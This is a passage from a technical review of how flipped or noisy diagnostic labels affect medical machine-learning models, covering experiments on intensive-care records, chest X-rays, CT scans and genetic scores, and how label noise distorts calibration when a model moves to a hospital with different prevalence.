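At a 60–40 split, random guessing gives an AUPRC of 0.60, or 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if the "weighted average" that Thiagarajan and colleagues report is taken over both classes. The chance level could also be higher than 0.60, because an AUPRC of 0.85 is high for an AUROC of 0.74 at 60% prevalence. If the model's scores for positive and negative patients follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC corresponds to an AUPRC of about 0.80 at 60% prevalence and about 0.86 at 70%. Flipping 20% of the diagnoses therefore removed a fifth of the model's AUPRC margin over chance if guessing gives 0.60, but a third if it gives 0.70. The AUROC margin over chance, which is always 0.5, fell from 0.24 to 0.19, or about a fifth.

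The same problem affects comparisons with the other shifts. Training on patients under 60 and testing on older ones gave the highest AUPRC among them, 0.90, but its AUROC was 0.62, tied for the lowest of all fourteen. Both scores are possible if about 85% of the older patients were positive, in which case the model was barely better than guessing. The range from 0.65 to 0.9 therefore partly reflects how common the diseases were in each target set.

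The ordinarily trained models had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.77 across the fourteen tests. The two tests with flipped labels were in the upper half, at 0.71 and 0.69. In another test on the same respiratory-to-cardiac pair, changing the sampling rate between source and target reduced AUROC from 0.74 to 0.67 and AUPRC from 0.85 to 0.79, slightly more than flipping 20% of the labels did.

### What the experiment leaves open

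The study emulated a new setting by sorting one hospital's patients, so the source and target groups shared the same equipment and the same staff assigning the codes. The pair chosen for the flips also transferred well without them. Only one of the fourteen tests had a higher AUROC. Moving a model to another hospital can be much harder. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained models on intensive-care databases from the Netherlands, Switzerland and the US (334,812 stays) and tested each on the others. In the worst case, a model for acute kidney injury trained on Dutch patients lost 0.21 in AUROC when tested on American patients.

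Thiagarajan and colleagues' 2018 table also lists scores only for target patients. Showing that wrong labels do more harm after a move would require knowing how much the flips lowered scores on held-out source patients too. Without that comparison, the 0.05 loss could be no larger than the loss from training on worse labels without a move.

When 60% of patients are positive, symmetric noise also has little chance to do harm. Flipping 10% of the labels leaves 58% of patients labelled positive, and about 7% of those positive labels are false. Flipping 20% leaves 56% labelled positive, with 14% of those labels false. At hospital A's 10% prevalence, flipping 10% made half of the positive labels false. Few intensive-care diagnoses are present in 60% of patients. In Harutyunyan's data, the most common single category, essential hypertension, has a prevalence of 42%, and pneumonia 14%.

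The unflipped labels also contained errors. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, ran text-recognition software over the diagnosis lists in MIMIC-III discharge summaries and compared the results with the hospital's codes. The hospital had potentially missed between 0 and 35% of occurrences of each of the ten most common codes, including 16% for hypertension. Reviewers marked about 88% of a sample of the suggested extra codes as correct, so most of the gaps look real. Longer diagnosis lists tended to have more missing codes (a correlation of 0.50), which suggests that coders miss more in complicated patients.

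Unlike random flips, these errors go mostly in one direction and depend on the patient. The flips also don't simply add to them, because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If a share *e* of the labels is already wrong and the experimenter flips a share *f* at random, the share of wrong labels becomes *e* + *f* − 2*ef*. If *e* is 10%, the experiment compared labels that were 10%, 18% and 26% wrong, instead of the intended 0%, 10% and 20%. Grouping the diseases probably reduces *e* somewhat, since a patient with several respiratory diagnoses stays positive when one code is missing. But the target labels have the same kind of errors, so all the scores in the table measure agreement with the hospital's coders.

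No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment apart from the 2019 revision. Later researchers have flipped labels in similar data without moving the model to another hospital. *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Tjandra and Wiens, 2023) used MIMIC-III, and *Dynamical Label Augmentation and Calibration for Noisy Electronic Health Records* (Li, Luo and Aickelin, 2025) used two other databases of hospital records. *GreenRFM* (2026) describes flipping CT labels at six rates and testing on clean scans from the same dataset.

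### A stronger test

A better version of the flipping experiment is now fairly easy to run with public data. The obvious second setting is eICU, a database from 208 US hospitals. Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani (2019) grouped its diagnosis codes into the same 25 categories for 49,299 patients in *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset*, and published their code. Their inputs include the admission diagnosis, which nearly reveals the diagnosis label, so a flipping experiment should leave it out.

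The eICU labels come from diagnoses recorded during the intensive-care stay, while the MIMIC-III codes cover the whole admission. Moving a model between the two would therefore change the labelling convention as well as the patients. Researchers could limit the labelling difference by adding a diagnosis that can be computed in every hospital by the same published rule, as Rockenschaub and colleagues did for acute kidney injury and sepsis. Much of the software for this already exists. The *ricu* package (Bennett, Plečko and colleagues, 2021) loads about 100 variables from four American and European databases in a common format, and the benchmark framework used in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) builds on it to select patients and define labels consistently.

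Each model needs a score on held-out patients from its own hospital and another on patients from the new hospital, both measured against unflipped labels. The quantity of interest is how much more flipping lowers the score at the new hospital than at the original one. Rockenschaub and colleagues also recommend training an "oracle" model on the new hospital's data to see what score is achievable there. Their sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, so it seemed to transfer perfectly, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 there.

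A simple model such as logistic regression should run alongside the neural network. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, simpler models transferred between a European hospital and MIMIC-IV more reliably than complex ones, which often overfitted to local patterns. Complex models may also fit wrong labels more readily, so the network's performance could drop more at a new hospital for both reasons.

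The flips should cover several rates, say 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and all three kinds of noise. For class-conditional noise, the experimenter could remove diagnoses without adding any, as careless coding does. If 60% of patients are positive, an overall error rate of 20% then means missing a third of the positive patients, which is close to the top of Searle's range.

To simulate instance-dependent noise, Tjandra and Wiens give each feature a random weight, score each patient by the weighted sum of their features, and flip the labels of the patients with the highest scores (the top 30% for a 30% noise rate). The errors then depend on the patient, but every label above the cut-off is wrong. *m*(*x*) and *f*(*x*) are both 1 there, which breaks the usual theoretical limit on their sum. The random weights are also unrelated to how hard a case is. It would be more realistic to flip each label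 with a probability that rises with the case's difficulty but always stays below one half. Difficulty could be measured by how much several models trained on the original labels disagree about the case.

Testing three kinds of noise at five rates each, plus the unflipped labels, gives 16 conditions. Tjandra and Wiens ran each of their experiments ten times. Doing the same here, with a new draw of flipped labels for each run, would take 160 training runs for each neural network moved in one direction, or 320 for both.

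The results should include AUROC, AUPRC with the target's prevalence beside it, and calibration. Weighted averages alone can hide a complete failure. In Li's experiment, some models put every eICU patient in the same class and still had a weighted F1 score (an average of precision and recall across classes) of 0.86. Calibration matters because symmetric flips can distort predicted risks without changing how patients are ranked. A model that perfectly fitted labels with 10% symmetric noise would predict a 14% risk for a patient whose true risk is 5%, since 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. Training on balanced batches, as Thiagarajan and colleagues did, distorts the risks further. The experimenter should measure calibration before and after recalibrating the model on the new hospital's patients.

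## How much accuracy is lost at other flip rates and on other data?

Thiagarajan and colleagues flipped 20% of their intensive-care labels, and AUROC fell by about 0.05. In other experiments, flipping 16% to 20% of the labels led to losses of 0.01 to 0.20. The experiments differed in dataset size, how many labels were already wrong, the number of possible diagnoses, the direction of the flips and how the models were trained.

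The exact scores from 2020 to 2023 are mainly of historical interest because the neural networks in those experiments started from random weights, whereas developers now often start from a model pretrained on other images. The experiments are still useful for showing what makes wrong labels more or less harmful.

### Chest X-rays with clean and noisy labels

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, trained a 121-layer network to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, using three sets of 15,783 films each. The first set came from two Korean hospitals, where a chest radiologist had checked every film against the patient's nearest CT scan. The other two were samples from the public NIH collection and Stanford's public CheXpert collection, for which software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports.

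The team flipped between 1% and 32% of the training labels and did not change the validation or test labels. The table gives the loss in AUROC compared with training on unflipped labels, so a negative number is a gain.

| Training labels flipped | Korean hospitals | NIH | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| 2% | 0.097 | −0.020 | 0.003 |
| 4% | 0.107 | −0.041 | 0.005 |
| 8% | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
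| 16% | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 32% | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

Jang and colleagues report that the loss in accuracy became significant at a 2% flip rate on the Korean films (p = .04), but was not significant on the public collections at rates up to 16%. They conclude that networks are very sensitive to wrong labels, and that the public labels were already so noisy that a few more errors made no visible difference.

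The p-values can't all be right. The Korean test set had 3,291 films, so the standard error of a difference between two AUROCs is about 0.01. Even the loss of 0.080 at 1% should be highly significant, but the paper gives p = .08. For CheXpert, it gives p = .86 for a loss of 0.048 and p < .001 for a smaller loss of 0.028.

Training variation is a bigger problem. The team trained one network per flip rate, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and they acknowledge that 20 was sometimes too few for accuracy to level off. On the NIH films, flipping 4% of the labels raised AUROC by 0.041, so chance alone probably moves a score by about that much. All six Korean losses are measured against the same clean run, so they would all be inflated if that run scored high by chance. The pattern of the losses suggests that this happened, since flipping 1% of the labels changed at most 125 films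 and lowered AUROC by 0.080, while going from 1% to 8% changed almost 900 more and lowered it by only another 0.038.

There is decent evidence that the public labels were wrong fairly often. Three physicians each re-read 100 films from each collection and agreed with 65% to 84% of the NIH labels and 61% to 77% of the CheXpert labels. A radiologist re-read 200 films from each collection twice and agreed with about two-thirds of the NIH labels and four-fifths of the CheXpert labels. But the radiologist's two readings of the CheXpert films reportedly matched each other on only 112 of 200. That figure is impossible if every answer was "normal" or "abnormal", because the two readings matched the labels on 162 and 154 films and so must have matched each other on at least 116. Either way, the radiologist's readings are an unreliable standard for judging the CheXpert labels.

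Existing noise shouldn't protect a dataset from further flips, though. Suppose a share *e* of the labels is already wrong. Then a share 1 − *e* of the abnormal films have the label "abnormal", and so do a share *e* of the normal films. The model learns from the gap between these two shares, which is 1 − 2*e*. Flipping a further share *f* at random shrinks the gap to

(1 − 2*e*)(1 − 2*f*).

The number of cases needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. Flipping a share *f* of the labels therefore leaves a dataset about as informative as (1 − 2*f*)² of the original cases, whatever *e* was. At a 16% flip rate, this is 46% of the cases in both the Korean and the public collections. At 2% it is 92%, and losing 8% of the training films should not lower AUROC by 0.10, which is another reason to suspect the clean run.

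Errors in the public *test* labels explain the flat curves better. If a share *e* of the test labels is wrong at random and the classes are about equally common, a model with a true AUROC of *A* will appear to score

0.5 + (1 − 2*e*)(*A* − 0.5).

With a quarter of the test labels wrong, every loss appears half its real size. A real loss of 0.10 would show up as 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from the chance variation in the NIH column. So Jang and colleagues are probably right that the public labels were noisy, but the noise hid the damage the flips caused. The models trained on public films also did poorly at every flip rate on the few films whose labels the radiologist had corrected.

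A model's score on a public collection's own test labels is also a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes models that scored well on films from the collection they were trained on but consistently badly on films from other collections, even with no labels flipped. F1 and AUPRC fell much more than AUROC. The best model for the NIH collection had a sensitivity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, so it missed almost every positive case at its usual cut-off.

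### Errors in one direction

Clinicians' mistakes often run mostly one way. About 90% of misdiagnoses between the two main inflammatory bowel diseases are cases of Crohn's disease diagnosed as ulcerative colitis, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Profiling the inflammatory bowel diseases using genetics, serum biomarkers, and smoking information*. To tell the two diseases apart, they built a genetic score, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants. They trained it on 28,600 patients from an international consortium and tested it on 3,047 patients from the Cedars-Sinai medical centre in Los Angeles who were not in the consortium's data.

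The score explained 19.3% of the variation in diagnosis among the test patients when trained on the original diagnoses. After the researchers flipped 20% of the training diagnoses, equally in both directions, it explained about three-quarters as much. The score trained on the original diagnoses lost about as much accuracy when applied to Jewish patients, who differ genetically from the training patients (14.3% explained). By the rule above, a training set with 20% of its diagnoses flipped is only as informative as an unflipped one with 36% as many patients. Accuracy falls proportionally less because it grows slowly once a dataset is as large as this one, which has 28,600 patients.

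The team then made nine flips from Crohn's disease to ulcerative colitis for every flip the other way. They report that the score kept about 80% of its explained variance even with 50% of the training diagnoses flipped, and they attribute this to the remaining quality of the ulcerative colitis diagnoses. This is hard to believe if the 50% refers to all 28,600 training patients. That would mean 14,300 flips, 12,870 of them from Crohn's disease to ulcerative colitis. Four-fifths of all the Crohn's patients would be mislabeled, and more than half of the people labeled with colitis would have Crohn's disease, leaving almost no information to learn from. The 50% may refer to a smaller group, so the 20% result is safer to use.

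*Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* (Ding, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) compared random and one-directional flips more systematically. Its models classified 30-second pulse recordings from a light sensor on the finger as good enough to use or not. This isn't a diagnosis, but the labels were unusually clean, with a kappa of 0.87 between five annotators on a trial set. The training set had about 78,000 recordings, 70% of them good, from 3,764 intensive-care patients in San Francisco. The test set had 2,683 recordings from 13 patients at the same centre.

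| Model | 10% random | 50% random | 50% of good flipped to bad | 50% of bad flipped to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network reading the raw signal | 96.8% | 73.3% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| Network reading a plot of the signal | 97.2% | 76.7% | 92.1% | 89.4% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 94.9% | 71.8% | 83.1% | 87.1% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 61.4% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

A model that always answered "good" would have 70% accuracy. When half of all labels are flipped at random, the labels contain no information, so it isn't surprising that the models scored near 70%.

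Ding and colleagues found that 10,000 flips from bad to good cost the raw-signal network about 9 percentage points more accuracy than 10,000 flips of the other kinds. They suggest that such flips worsen the imbalance between the classes and blur a strict definition of "good". There is a simpler reason too. Because bad recordings are the smaller class, 10,000 flips affect 42% of them, compared with 18% of the good ones. A model that learned these labels perfectly would give an obviously bad recording only a 58% chance of being bad, so small errors would push it over the cut-off. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off can therefore collapse while the model still ranks recordings correctly. (The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant across the whole experiment.)

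For CT scans, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. *GreenRFM* covers 30 findings in abdominal scans, which a large language model labelled as present, absent or uncertain from the radiologists' reports. The AUROC was 0.856 with the original labels. Turning all the uncertain labels into "absent" reduced it to 0.828, but turning only a fifth of them into "present" reduced it to 0.780. Flipping a fifth of all labels at random did less damage, reducing it to 0.795.

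This is probably because most "uncertain" labels mean only that the report doesn't mention the finding. In 14,038 scans from a Chinese hospital, for example, 82% had no definite label for hiatal hernia. Radiologists rarely list everything a patient doesn't have, so "absent" is usually the correct guess.

The language model's own mistakes were also mostly in the harmless direction. A radiologist checked 565 of its labels, chosen to include many difficult sentences, and found that it had marked 3 absent findings as present, 25 present findings as absent, and 82 present findings as uncertain. A network trained on its labels scored 0.874, slightly better than one trained on the dataset's official labels (0.858).

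For a simulated genetic disease, *Using machine learning to predict and analyze complex trait diseases* relabels a share of the sick people in the training data as healthy. The AUROC stays above 0.9 until about 10% of these people are mislabeled, then falls faster.

None of these flips depends on how hard a case is. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* tests both random flips and flips concentrated on ambiguous images, using six sets of medical images. Its new model clearly beats three rival methods under heavy random noise, but the paper doesn't claim an advantage when the flips concentrate on ambiguous images, where a model can learn the errors.

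### The number of possible diagnoses

With two classes, labels become useless at a flip rate of 50%, but with more classes they remain useful at much higher rates. Khanal, Hasan and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the impact of class-dependent label noise in medical image classification*, scrambled the labels of every class except one in two public datasets of 28 × 28 pixel images. OrganAMNIST has 34,581 training images of 11 organs on CT, and PathMNIST has 89,996 training images of 9 tissue types. In both, accuracy on the scrambled classes started at around 90% and declined gradually until the researchers were replacing 80% of the labels, then fell sharply.

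The position of the cliff follows from counting. If *K* classes are scrambled and each label changes with probability *p* to one of the other *K* − 1, the correct label is still the most common one as long as

1 − *p* > *p*/(*K* − 1), or *p* < (*K* − 1)/*K*.

The limit is 90% for the organs, where *K* is 10, and 87.5% for the tissues, where *K* is 8. A network that tolerates 60% noise on such data might not tolerate 40% on a yes-or-no question. Pathologists' errors, unlike the wrong labels in these data, aren't spread evenly, so a much lower error rate could make one particular wrong label more common than the right one.

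Khanal and colleagues focused mainly on the class whose labels they had not flipped. For the organ images, where the classes look different from each other, accuracy on that class hardly changed. For the tissue images it varied a lot between runs, and for smooth muscle it even improved as the other labels got noisier. They conclude that label noise in one class affects other classes that look similar. However, they measured the share of a class's images that the model classified correctly, which ignores false positives. Accuracy on smooth muscle might have improved simply because the network was less able to identify the other tissues and predicted smooth muscle more often.

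Models can also fail to use much of the information in noisy labels. With 50% symmetric noise on PathMNIST, the correct label is still eight times as common as any other label. Yet the best competing method in *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* reached only 58.0% accuracy, while the paper's own model reached 89.8%.

### Dataset size, early stopping and extra training data

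Neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and individual wrong labels later, which is why stopping training early helps. Ding and colleagues stopped when the loss on a validation set had not improved for six epochs, and credit this for some of their networks' robustness. Khanal and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on correctly labelled validation images. Jang and colleagues also used unflipped validation labels to choose their networks but still report large drops in accuracy on the Korean films, so clean validation labels do not always prevent such drops. Few hospitals would have clean labels for a disputed diagnosis.

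Dataset size probably explains part of the difference in results between Jang's Korean films (at most 12,500 for training and validation) and Ding's 78,000 recordings. The comparison is rough, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. But Liu and colleagues found that, on a single task, their score explained more variance as the training set grew.

Ding's networks lost less accuracy than the simpler models, which seems to contradict the idea that complex models fit wrong labels more readily. But the support vector machine was at a disadvantage because the team reused settings from an earlier study, including a heavy penalty (C = 314) for misfitting training examples. That penalty is reasonable when labels are clean, but when some are wrong, it pushes the model to fit those too. A version tuned for noisy labels would probably have done better.

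*GreenRFM* shows how much a second source of information can help. Its image network first learns from the labels alone, then learns to match each scan with the text of its report. After both stages, the network can diagnose a scan by comparing the image with a written description of the finding.

| Labels flipped at random | AUROC after the first stage | AUROC after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
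| 0% | 0.856 | 0.835 |
| 20% | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| 40% | 0.529 | 0.775 |
| 60% | 0.416 | 0.767 |
| 80% | 0.201 | 0.789 |
| 100% | 0.135 | 0.826 |

First-stage scores can fall below 0.5 because a model trained on mostly wrong labels learns to reverse its answers. If every label is wrong, the model still learns the findings, but its AUROC should be about 1 − 0.856 = 0.144. The second stage corrects the reversal, presumably because the reports still describe the scans correctly. Its scores are lowest at flip rates of 40% and 60%, where the flipped labels are least informative, but even there it loses only about 0.07. Pretraining on other images could give similar protection, since a network that has already learned to recognize anatomy depends less on the labels, but this experiment doesn't test that.

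### Flipping labels and then changing the setting

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have flipped diagnostic labels and then tested the model at another hospital. *GreenRFM* reports scores from another hospital only for the model trained on unflipped labels, which scored 0.835 on its own dataset and 0.732 at a Chinese hospital. That drop is larger than any caused by flipping after the second stage. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, a study of gestational diabetes, trains and tests on patients from a single dataset. Newer benchmarks, such as the one by Ma and colleagues, mainly compare training methods.

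*CanID* (Putnam, Gout and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to answering this question. It describes a program that identifies the type of a child's cancer from gene activity, and lists mislabelled training samples among the problems the program can handle. The program was 99% accurate for solid tumours and 92% to 93% accurate for blood cancers in independent datasets, but those scores are for the model trained on carefully checked labels, so they don't measure the accuracy lost to mislabelling.

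*Prototypical graph based deep label propagation with semantic augmentation* trains a model to recognise emotions from EEGs after replacing 5% to 25% of the source labels with random ones, then tests it on unseen target data. Accuracy falls only slightly. Some of the random labels will be correct by chance, so the share of wrong labels is lower than the share replaced. The model is moved between people, and it predicts emotions rather than diagnoses.

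In *UI-Styler* (Do-Tran, Le and Huang, 2025), the wrong labels affect the adaptation to a new device rather than the diagnostic model. The program changes the appearance of breast ultrasound images from a new device so that an existing classifier can classify them. It learns what benign and malignant tumours look like from images taken on the original device and labelled by the classifier itself. (The paper calls the original device the target because the program converts images to its style.) Replacing 40% of these labels with wrong ones reduced the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.868, slightly below the 0.873 achieved without any adaptation.

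Wrong labels had little chance to do harm in this test, so the result is weak evidence of robustness. The classifier was frozen, so wrong labels could only affect the adaptation. Of the twelve pairs of datasets in the paper, the noise test used the one where adaptation raised AUROC the least (0.008, compared with 0.111 for the best pair). The test set had about 195 images, and the number classified correctly with and without adaptation differed by only five.

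Among the diagnostic experiments, only Liu and colleagues trained on flipped labels and tested on patients from elsewhere. They report the effect of flipping only for the Cedars-Sinai patients, so their results can't show whether wrong labels do more harm when a model is moved. With the original diagnoses, a score trained on half of the consortium's patients did about equally well on the other half and at Cedars-Sinai.

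### Flip rates and losses compared

The losses below are in AUROC unless the table gives another measure. They aren't directly comparable between rows, because what a 20% flip rate means depends on whether there are two classes or eleven, and on whether labels are flipped in all classes or only one.

| Experiment | Data | Flips | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, 2020 | 15,783 chest X-rays, CT-checked labels | 2%, 16%, 32% random | Same hospitals | Lost 0.097, 0.197, 0.176 |
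| Same | 15,783 NIH X-rays | 2%, 16%, 32% random | Same collection, noisy labels | Gained 0.020, lost 0.014, lost 0.111 |
| Same | 15,783 CheXpert X-rays | 2%, 16%, 32% random | Same collection, noisy labels | Lost 0.003, 0.022, 0.028 |
| Ding and colleagues, 2022 | About 78,000 pulse recordings | 10% and 50% random | 13 patients, same centre | Networks 97% and 73–77% accurate (always answering "good" gives 70%) |
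| Same | Same | 50% of one class | Same | Networks 85–92% accurate |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Genes of 28,600 bowel disease patients | 20%, equal in both directions | Independent cohort | Kept about 75% of explained variance |
| Khanal and colleagues, 2023 | 34,581 organ and 89,996 tissue images | 20–100% of all classes but one | Same datasets | Gradual loss up to 80%, then collapse |
| Do-Tran and colleagues, 2025 | Breast ultrasound | 40% of the labels used for adaptation | Images from another device | Lost 0.014 |
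| *GreenRFM*, 2026 | Abdominal CT, 30 findings | 20% and 40% random | Same dataset | Lost 0.061 and 0.327 (0.025 and 0.060 after learning from reports) |
| Same | Same | All uncertain labels set to absent, or to present | Same dataset | Lost 0.028, or 0.071 |

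## Why can flipped labels do little harm at home and more in a new hospital?

A model trained on flipped labels can rank patients correctly and still give nearly all of them the wrong risk. Tests at the hospital that trained it often miss this because they use AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. These errors start to matter when the model moves to a place where the disease is rarer. Large neural networks can also fit individual wrong labels, which can hurt their performance more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

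### What a model learns from flipped labels

Suppose an experimenter flips every training label with the same probability *r*, and take a patient whose true risk of pneumonia is *h*. A patient like this gets the label "pneumonia" in one of two ways. Either the patient has pneumonia and the label stays the same, which has probability *h*(1 − *r*), or the patient doesn't have it and the label flips, which has probability (1 − *h*)*r*. A model that fits the flipped labels as well as possible learns the sum:

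learned risk = *h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*)*r* = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*h*.

| True risk | Learned risk, 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 21% | 40% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 41% |
| 20% | 26% | 32% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% | 58% |

Flipping labels pulls every prediction towards 50%. As long as *r* is below one half, a patient with a higher true risk still gets a higher prediction, so the ranking and AUROC don't change. Patients also stay on the same side of 50%, so decisions at that cut-off don't change. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that a flexible enough model with enough data classifies equally well with or without the flips.

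Doctors often treat patients whose risk is well below 50%, since missing a pneumonia is usually worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics. Suppose a hospital treats anyone with a risk above 10%. A model trained with 20% of its labels flipped would predict 23% for a patient whose true risk is 5%. It would never predict less than 20%, so it would flag everyone for treatment.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that a threshold *t* on the true risk corresponds to *t* + *r*(1 − 2*t*) on the learned risk, where *r* is the probability that a label is flipped. With 20% of labels flipped, a 10% threshold becomes 26%. A hospital that used 26% would make the same decisions as with clean labels, but it would need to know *r*, which nobody knows for real diagnoses.

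Real records show a similar pattern. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* describes models that predict a first cardiovascular event from Dutch general practice records. Changing the definition of an event or the handling of missing values greatly affected calibration, but the models ranked patients essentially as well as before. These changes raised or lowered the recorded number of events, so they resemble errors in one direction more than random flips.

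Label errors that run mostly in one direction also change the true risk at which a model predicts 50%. If clinicians miss a share *m* of sick patients and raise false alarms for a share *f* of healthy ones, the model learns to predict a risk of *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*h*, where *h* is the true risk. At hospital A, cautious clinicians missed 30% of pneumonias and raised false alarms in 2% of other patients, so the predicted risk is 0.02 + 0.68*h*. A patient with a true risk of 60% gets a prediction of 43%, and only patients with a true risk above 71% get more than 50%. The ranking is still correct, and *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) shows that developers can train a model for the best AUROC without knowing the error rates.

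When the flip rate varies from patient to patient, the ranking can break too. Suppose clinicians never mislabel patients of one type, who have a true risk of 30%, but mislabel 40% of patients of another type, who have a true risk of 10%. The model then learns risks of 30% and 42%, which puts the two types in the wrong order. Menon and colleagues prove that the order is preserved if errors are most common near a true risk of 50% and become rarer towards 0% and 100%. This is a reasonable first guess for clinicians, who should make most of their mistakes on uncertain cases. Decisions made at a 50% threshold are preserved under a weaker condition, that each patient's flip rate is below one half and doesn't depend on whether the patient is sick.

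All of this assumes a model that can reproduce the learned risks, and logistic regression often can't. After 20% flips, the learned risk levels off at 20% and 80%, but logistic regression fits a curve that runs from 0% to 100%. van Rooyen and colleagues discuss a proof by Long and Servedio that, on some datasets, this kind of model does no better than guessing after symmetric flips, even though a straight line separates the true classes perfectly. Those datasets are contrived, and there is a simple remedy: a strong penalty on large weights makes most standard methods robust to symmetric flips. Ding's support vector machine had settings that did roughly the opposite.

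### The cost in training data

Flipping labels lowered AUROC in the experiments by Thiagarajan and Jang because the formula, under which the ranking survives, describes a model with unlimited data, and real datasets are finite. By the (1 − 2*r*)² rule from the chest X-ray experiments, finding a weak signal in balanced classes takes about 1/(1 − 2*r*)² times as many patients at a flip rate of *r*. That is 1.6 times as many at 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

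van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, reach the same factor from a general theory of damaged data. With clean labels, the bound on a model's excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* patients. Flips multiply the bound by up to 1/(1 − 2*r*) but don't change how fast it shrinks. Four times as many patients halve it in either case.

A decision tree sorts patients into groups and gives each group its majority diagnosis. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) gives a formula for how many patients in a group are enough for the majority label to be correct with a given probability. If 60% of a group truly have pneumonia and the probability is set at 95%, the formula gives about 150 patients with clean labels, 234 with 10% flipped, 416 with 20% flipped and 3,745 with 40% flipped. The paper describes these bounds as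 loose, so the ratios between the numbers are more useful than the numbers.

Flipped labels do more harm when the disease is rare. The variance of the labels is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of positive labels. When half the patients are sick, this variance is already at its maximum, so flips don't increase it. At 5% prevalence, nearly all the clean labels are negative, so flipping 20% of labels raises the positive share from 5% to 23% and makes the variance 3.7 times as large. Flips also shrink the gap between the labels of sick and healthy patients. Together, these effects mean that detecting a weak signal takes about ten times as many patients as with clean labels, compared with 2.8 times when half the patients are sick. Most flipping experiments with two classes have used common conditions, so they probably understate the harm for rare ones.

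Models trained on large datasets can stay accurate despite a lot of random label noise, because the wrong labels mostly cancel out. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), networks recognised handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy after training on labels that were barely more accurate than chance.

### When the new hospital has fewer sick patients

Suppose a model was trained on patients of whom 50% had pneumonia, and is then used at a hospital where only 5% have it. If pneumonia looks the same in both places and only the proportion of sick patients differs, the new hospital can correct the predictions by rescaling the odds, without collecting any labels. The odds of pneumonia before looking at the film are 1 to 1 in the training data and 1 to 19 at the new hospital, so the correction divides each patient's predicted odds by 19.

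Take a patient with a true risk of 90% by the source's standards.

| | Clean labels | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the source | 90% | 74% |
| Odds at the source | 9 | 2.85 |
| Odds at the target (divided by 19) | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Prediction at the target | 32% | 13% |

At the source, both predictions are above 50%, so a test of accuracy at that cut-off would find no difference between the models. At the target, a doctor who treats when the prediction is above 20% would treat this patient if using the clean model and send the patient home if using the noisy one. Even a 10% flip rate changes the decision, because it puts the corrected prediction at 19%, just below the doctor's threshold.

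With 20% of labels flipped, the highest prediction the model can make at the source hospital is 80%, or odds of 4. Dividing those odds by 19 gives a risk of 17% at the new hospital. The noisy model would therefore never recommend treatment there, even for a patient who certainly has pneumonia. Its AUROC would still be as good as the clean model's, so a validation study that reported only AUROC would miss the failure.

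The correction went wrong because it started from risks distorted by the flipped labels. If the developers know the flip rate, they can undo the flips before adjusting for prevalence. Here, (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.90, and the rest of the calculation then gives 32%. Some training methods build this step into the loss function. If the flip rate is unknown, the new hospital can recalibrate the model on its own outcomes. This works well here because the model's ranking of patients is intact, but it requires reliable local labels.

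### Memorisation

The learned-risk formula assumes that a model gives similar patients the average of their labels. A large neural network can instead fit each label separately, including the wrong ones, which is called memorisation. Borra and colleagues warn that memorisation produces deceptively good internal results in cancer imaging.

To fit a wrong label, a network needs some detail that sets the patient apart. If a healthy woman's X-ray is labeled "pneumonia", her lungs can't explain the label, so the network has to use something else, perhaps the grain of the image or the position of a cable. Researchers call details unrelated to the diagnosis nuisance features. At the hospital where the network was trained, these features have a limited effect on new patients because they raise some scores and lower others more or less at random. But a scanner at a new hospital can change the same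 feature in every X-ray at once, and then these effects can add up.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, turn this idea into a theorem about linear models. They assume that the signal features stay the same in the new setting, while the nuisance features shift by random amounts. They also assume that the shift tends to push against the weights that the model has put on those features. Under these conditions, the chance that a correctly detected positive case becomes a miss is at least 1 − *e*^(−Γ), where

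Γ = *k*(τγ − *C*/*k*)² / (2σ²*M*²).

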